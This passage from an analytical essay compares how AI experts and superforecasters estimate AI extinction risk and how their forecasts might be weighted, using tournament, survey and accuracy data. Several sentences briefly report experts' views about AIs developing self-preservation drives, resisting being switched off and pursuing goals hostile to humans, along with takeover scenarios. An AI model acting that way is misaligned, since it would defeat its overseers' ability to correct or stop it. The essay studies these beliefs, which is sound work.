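Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of danger.

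Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that XPT participants' estimates were correlated across risks, so people who gave high answers on one threat tended to give high answers on others. He suggested that some people may think the world is more fragile, or may have less faith in regulators. The experts also gave higher figures than the superforecasters for every potential cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Private information about AI can't explain their higher figures for the risks that don't involve AI.

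Personality may also matter. In a summary of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues note that the sceptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which suggests they may be more conscientious. Early readers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experience. These are ideas for a later study to test, because each group had 11 people and the researchers recruited the two groups in different ways.

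If outlook drives the estimates, the result of counting everyone equally mostly reflects how many people of each outlook were recruited. That is a reason to weight outlooks equally, although the split between outlooks may not match the split between superforecasters and experts. It is a stronger reason to report each outlook's forecast separately, because readers who have a view on whether the world is fragile can then choose the forecast that matches it.

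### Why AI experts disagree with each other

AI experts disagree about as strongly as the XPT's two camps do. Severin Field surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of belief. Experts who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

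Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that humans can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

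If Field is right, the concerned experts have information that the others lack, and they deserve more weight. But familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program in which Field carried out the survey.

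A small experiment within the survey also counts against Field's explanation. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about AI or other technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. With only 87 people divided among four short passages, only a large effect would have been detectable. The result is still consistent with the adversarial collaboration, in which weeks of reading and argument hardly changed anyone's views.

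Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied public debate instead of asking people questions. They used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into premises and conclusions. On existential risk, they had 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, and they compared them in pairs to find where the reasoning diverged.

| Type of premise | Share of the premises | Share of the root disagreements |
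|---|---|---|
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |

Factual claims made up more than a third of what the guests said but less than a fifth of their disagreement. They mostly disagreed about how AI will develop and what it will lead to. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AIs can contain a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control over a system that keeps modifying itself, and that the first catastrophic failure would leave no chance to try again.

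The method is limited because guests on one podcast are not a sample of experts, and because the language models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions across all topics. Still, the overall pattern matches the results of the adversarial collaboration. It suggests that private information explains only a small part of the disagreement, so looking up facts probably wouldn't settle it.

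### Shared error or shared opinion

Most of this evidence is about opinions, and if the members of a camp share an error, their agreement won't reveal it. Nobody can check the forecasts for 2100 yet, but we can ask whether a camp would have given much the same answer if the truth were different.

The most telling evidence of what separates the camps is the participants' trust in their own peers. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for the sceptics was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds about AI risk. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their own estimates had halved. If that happened, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, and everyone in the group would become less worried. Most sceptics would not change their estimates, so the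 gap between the camps could widen or narrow depending on the five researchers' views.

A camp that would lower its estimate to 6% because five researchers had changed their minds has probably also raised its estimate partly because of them. If those researchers are wrong, the whole camp is wrong too. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would more likely be responding to the new information that had changed their peers' minds than conforming for its own sake. Deferring would then be sensible, but the camp's opinions still would not be independent.

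People in the same camp reach their conclusion through different arguments, which suggests limits to how much they share. Koçak and colleagues catalogued more than thirty causal stories on each side of the debate about existential risk. The most common pessimistic story, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans, appeared in 14 chains of reasoning, compared with 106 pessimistic conclusions. The most common optimistic one, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, appeared in ten. People who reach the same conclusion through many different arguments are less likely to be making one big mistake, unless they settled on the conclusion first and found the arguments afterwards, as Karger and colleagues suspect.

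A person who gives a high or low estimate for one threat tends to do the same for the others. This correlation alone doesn't show whether members of a camp err in the same direction, since the errors of a pessimistic superforecaster and an optimistic one would partly cancel out. The tendency produces a shared error only to the extent that a camp has more than its share of pessimists or optimists. The experts' higher figures for every threat suggest that their camp had more than its share of pessimists.

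Some shared error therefore seems likely within each camp, from borrowed figures, trusted peers and common starting assumptions, though none of the studies measures it. In the variance model, a within-camp correlation of only 0.05 moves the weights most of the way from headcount to equal camps, and a correlation close to zero would be hard to defend given this evidence.

### Expertise or prior concern

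It is unclear whether "superforecaster" and "AI expert" are the right camps. LeCun and Yampolskiy have similar training, yet Field's survey cites Yampolskiy's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe as 99% and LeCun's as effectively zero. That gap is far larger than any difference between the medians of the XPT's two groups.

Field asked safety researchers and academics how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations of all the answers. The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts differed by about half a standard deviation, measured in orders of magnitude. The comparison is rough because the scales differ and Field had only about ten safety researchers, but divisions within the profession seem to be sharper than the division between the profession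 and outsiders.

In the adversarial collaboration, too, the camps did not divide neatly by profession. Two of the sceptics were domain experts, and several of the concerned participants had strong public records as short-range forecasters. In the XPT, Karger and colleagues found signs of motivated reasoning among strong proponents of AI risk, a group they defined by its views rather than its profession.

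Dividing forecasters into camps by prior concern has a serious drawback, because their prior concern is nearly the same thing as their forecast. Even dividing them by career has this problem, since Field's safety researchers presumably chose their careers because they thought the risks were real. An analyst who gives the worried and unworried groups equal weight ignores how many people hold each view.

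Expertise separates people less cleanly than worry about AI does, but it is at least a reason to think that someone knows something about AI, whereas a person can be worried about it without knowing anything.

Existing studies can't settle what separates the camps, because the groups they recruited differed in several ways at once. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether differences came from views about risk, forecasting skill or professional training, because their experts were all highly concerned and their superforecasters were relatively sceptical. The XPT confounded these traits less completely, and its roughly 34 experts who had attended an effective altruism meetup could be compared with the 46 or so who hadn't. If both groups of experts gave similar answers, well above the superforecasters', expertise would be the better way to divide the camps. If the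 experts who had never attended answered like superforecasters, the XPT's camps would mostly reflect a difference in social circles.

A new panel could recruit worried superforecasters and sceptical AI researchers in the same numbers as calm superforecasters and worried researchers. The organizers could check which forecasters make similar errors on questions with known answers. If a worried superforecaster's errors resembled a worried researcher's more than a calm superforecaster's, outlook would be the right basis for the camps. Half of the weight that the XPT's AI experts get under equal-camp weighting would then be given to them for the wrong reason.

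## Whether either weighting forecasts better

Some of the XPT's questions have now resolved, so the camps can also be weighted by accuracy. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172 in the tournament. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. If one camp had forecast clearly better than the other, that would be a reason to give it more weight, whatever its size.

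Neither weighting produced better forecasts. The institute measured accuracy in standard deviations so that questions about dollars, tonnes and probabilities could be compared on one scale. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

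This supports one of the two assumptions behind headcount weighting, that everyone's errors are about equally large. It isn't evidence for or against the other, that the errors are independent, because two camps can be equally accurate even if everyone within each camp makes the same mistakes.

Taking the median of all participants' forecasts produces a gain of about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. This gain can't be credited to headcount weighting, because the full pool is split almost evenly between superforecasters and experts. A real test would score a headcount median and a median that weights the two groups equally on questions where one group is much larger than the other.

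Two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, also outperformed individual participants. The pooled median may have beaten the no-change formula, but there was no sign that it beat the trend formula. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits such formulas. Still, an analyst could have done about as well on these questions by extending the current trend as by using any weighting of the two camps.

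The clearest difference in accuracy was between the participants and a comparison group of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. This matters for panels like LEAP, where counting every respondent equally gives the public most of the weight. But the score measures individual accuracy, and the average of a thousand people's forecasts could still be good if their errors are mostly random.

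### Four AI results

The camps differed more on AI than the overall scores suggest. Three of the resolved questions covered language-model benchmarks: MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems; MMLU, multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. The fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The best MATH score by January 2025 was 94.8%, according to the Metaculus question *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Matthew Barnett, 2021).

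The table shows the probability that each camp gave to what happened, and the mean of the two under each weighting.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Headcount | Equal camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 11.6% | 16.1% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% | 31.8% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 13.4% | 17.2% |

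The headcount column assumes 88 superforecasters and 29 experts, the numbers who answered about AI extinction. Turnout on the benchmark questions may have differed, so these shares are only illustrative. The headcount average would be 12.0% if experts made up 15% of the pool and 14.9% if they made up 35%. It stays below the equal-weight average of 17.2% as long as superforecasters outnumber experts. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities gives 12.4% by headcount and 15.8% when the two groups are weighted equally.

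Equal weighting did better than headcount weighting on all four results, but both did poorly. Equal weighting's Brier score was 0.69 and headcount weighting's was 0.76, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. That comparison is harsh, because the institute singled out these results as surprises after they happened, but it shows that the difference between the weightings is small compared with how far both were from 0.25.

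### Hydrogen and carbon capture

On climate technology, by contrast, superforecasters came closer than experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

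If the experts here are the XPT's nine climate specialists, headcount weighting gives them 9% of the weight against 89 superforecasters, and the mean forecasts are $4.41 for hydrogen and 346,000 tonnes for carbon capture. Weighting the two groups equally changes the means to $4.00 and 460,000 tonnes, both further from the actual outcomes. Equal weighting increases the error more than it would with 29 experts, because it adds more to the share of a smaller group.

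There is a simple rule for which weighting comes closer. Call the two pooled forecasts H (headcount) and E (equal camps), and the outcome y. The difference between their squared errors is

(H − y)² − (E − y)² = (H − E)(H + E − 2y)

Equal weighting forecasts better if the outcome, y, is closer to the equally weighted forecast, E, than to the headcount forecast, H. In all six cases above, the outcome lay outside the range of the two camps' forecasts, so the better weighting was the one that gave more weight to the camp closer to the outcome.

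The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields. Progress turned out to be fast in AI and slow in climate technology. Six questions are too few to tell whether the experts did better on AI because of their knowledge of it or because of a general optimism about their own field that happened to be right for AI.

Sometimes both groups' forecasts are so far off that the weighting hardly matters. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with figures from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch put yearly growth in spending on the largest AI experiments at between 34% and 91%. Superforecasters' figures ranged from 6.4% to 11%, and those of experts in all fields from 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch's figures are also estimates, but no weighting of the two groups' forecasts comes close to them.

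### How many questions would be enough

If the four AI results are independent, the chance of seeing all four is the product of their probabilities. On that assumption, the results are 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', and three times as likely when the two groups are weighted equally as when every respondent counts equally.

But the four results are closely related. Three are scores of language models, and the same improvement in those models raised all three. *AI forecasting two years in* describes an earlier, similar surprise outside the XPT, in which the first year's results on MATH and MMLU were far into the upper tail of commissioned forecasts. If the four XPT results amount to a single surprise, the fair figure is the geometric mean of the four ratios, which favors the experts by 2.8 to 1 and equal weighting by only 1.3 to 1.

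A few surprises can also outweigh many uneventful questions. Suppose superforecasters give 1% to some disaster, experts give 3%, and it doesn't happen. The superforecasters gain only ln(0.99/0.97), or 0.020, on a logarithmic score for being closer. The experts gained ln(8.6/2.3), or 1.32, from the olympiad result. It would take about 65 uneventful questions like this one to cancel that result, so the overall ranking depends heavily on whether a rare event falls within the test.

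Even with unrelated questions, it is hard to tell which weighting forecasts better because their forecasts are so similar. Suppose equal weighting gives 17.2% on every question, headcount weighting gives 13.4%, and the events happen 17.2% of the time, so equal weighting is exactly right. Equal weighting then has a 53% chance of having the better score after four independent questions, about a two-thirds chance after 38, and a 95% chance after roughly a thousand.

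Two forecasters are easier to tell apart if one is much noisier, but the noisier one can still win by luck. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, cites a simulation in which a noisier forecaster won 24% of 50-question tournaments.

The variance model assumes camps of 88 and 29 forecasters with the same within-camp correlation. Under these assumptions, weighting the camps equally has a smaller expected error than counting every respondent when that correlation exceeds about 0.022.

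| Within-camp correlation | Typical error with equal camps, compared with headcount |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% larger |
| 0.022 | the same |
| 0.05 | 5% smaller |
| 0.3 | 10% smaller |
| 1 | 11% smaller |

Equal weighting therefore can't reduce the typical error in the XPT by more than 11%, however strongly errors are correlated within each camp. It is more accurate over most of the range of possible correlations, but by too little to detect with 38 questions.

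### Clusters in economic forecasting

Economists can run much longer tests because new figures for inflation or output arrive every month or quarter. In 2006 Marco Aiolfi and Allan Timmermann tested a method that averages forecasts within clusters and then across them. They used many statistical models that forecast economic variables in the G7 countries.

Their method sorts the models into clusters by past accuracy and averages the forecasts within each cluster. It then estimates the best weights for the cluster averages from past results and moves those weights part of the way back toward equality. The method worked well on data that the economists had not used to fit it.

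This gives some support for treating a cluster as a unit, but the support is limited because the clusters group models by past accuracy, whereas the XPT's camps differ in background and have nearly the same accuracy. The third step also needs a long record of outcomes, which doesn't exist for extinction. That leaves the other three steps, and the first is of little use when the camps' scores are 0.18 standard deviations apart.

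Past accuracy does not always predict future accuracy either. Among models of expected stock returns, rankings persisted for most groups but not for those at the top, and the worst models in one period often became the best in the next. On average, an investor did best with models from the middle of the ranking. An analyst who gave AI experts extra weight because of their record in forecasting MATH and MMLU results would take a similar risk.

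In choosing investment portfolios, the combinations that did best avoided estimating weights or estimated as little as possible. This supports simple weights over elaborate ones, but it doesn't help choose between headcount and equal-camp weights, because both are fixed before anyone sees a result.

### Short-run accuracy and views about 2100

Ignoring the camps and giving more weight to individuals who forecast well would barely change the XPT's estimate for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the quarters' median estimates of long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

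A short formula shows how much an undetected correlation could matter. If xᵢ is a person's forecast in log-odds and wᵢ is the weight that the person earns for accuracy, then

weighted average = simple average + r × (s_w / w̄) × s_x

where r is the correlation between weights and forecasts, s_w and s_x are their standard deviations, and w̄ is the average weight. Suppose the weights typically vary by half their average and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.7 orders of magnitude, as the answers about AI extinction roughly do. With about 150 people, a true correlation of 0.16 could easily go undetected. It would shift the estimate by 0.14 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.4. Switching from headcount to equal camps changes the odds by a factor of 1.7, so the choice of weighting is worth more than any accuracy adjustment that these data could plausibly support.

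The result also weakens the argument that superforecasters deserve extra weight on extinction because of their record of accurate forecasts. Within the XPT, people who forecast the next few years well did not give consistently high or low estimates of the risks by 2100. The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave much lower estimates of AI extinction than the rest of their camps, but predicting other forecasters' answers is evidently a different skill from predicting what will happen.

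Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result from a newer survey about AI alone. Respondents who expected machines to match people at most tasks by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, whereas both camps in the XPT had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. A weighting that favors people who expect faster progress will therefore not forecast better every year.

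### The questions that resolve in 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute planned to compare forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050. The 2030 questions will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on extinction from people who forecast well over two or three. A strong correlation between accuracy on the 2030 questions and views on extinction would be the best reason yet to weight people by their forecasting record.

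The camps disagree sharply on some of these questions. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. Someone who starts out trusting each camp equally should put 90% of their trust in the experts after a yes, since the experts gave it nine times the probability. A no is more likely but should barely shift their trust, to 52% in the superforecasters, because both camps expect it.

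If that person applied the new weights to forecasts of AI extinction by 2100, the mean of the camps' medians would rise from 1.69% to 2.7% after a yes answer and fall to 1.6% after a no. That step is hard to justify, because a camp that is right about when AGI arrives can still be wrong about what follows. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the two sides agreed about AI's abilities by 2100 but not about the danger.

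Other questions can't help at all. Both camps expect about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the outcome won't favor either. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, acknowledge that many of the XPT's short-run questions have this flaw. Experts and superforecasters agreed on them but disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were meant to give early signs of.

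Some questions are more informative, but even their answers would remove little uncertainty. The best question McCaslin and colleagues tested that resolves by 2030 was whether AI systems will take basic powers away from many people in some country. For example, AI systems might keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. Learning the answer would remove, on average, about 3.6% of the study's superforecasters' uncertainty about AI extinction by 2100. None of the popular forecasting-site questions in the comparison would remove more than 0.3%.

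Humanity's survival would be the weakest evidence of which group forecasts better. Both groups thought human extinction from AI by 2030 so unlikely that survival until then would favor the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.0002 to 1. For survival until 2050, the ratio would be only 1.01 to 1.
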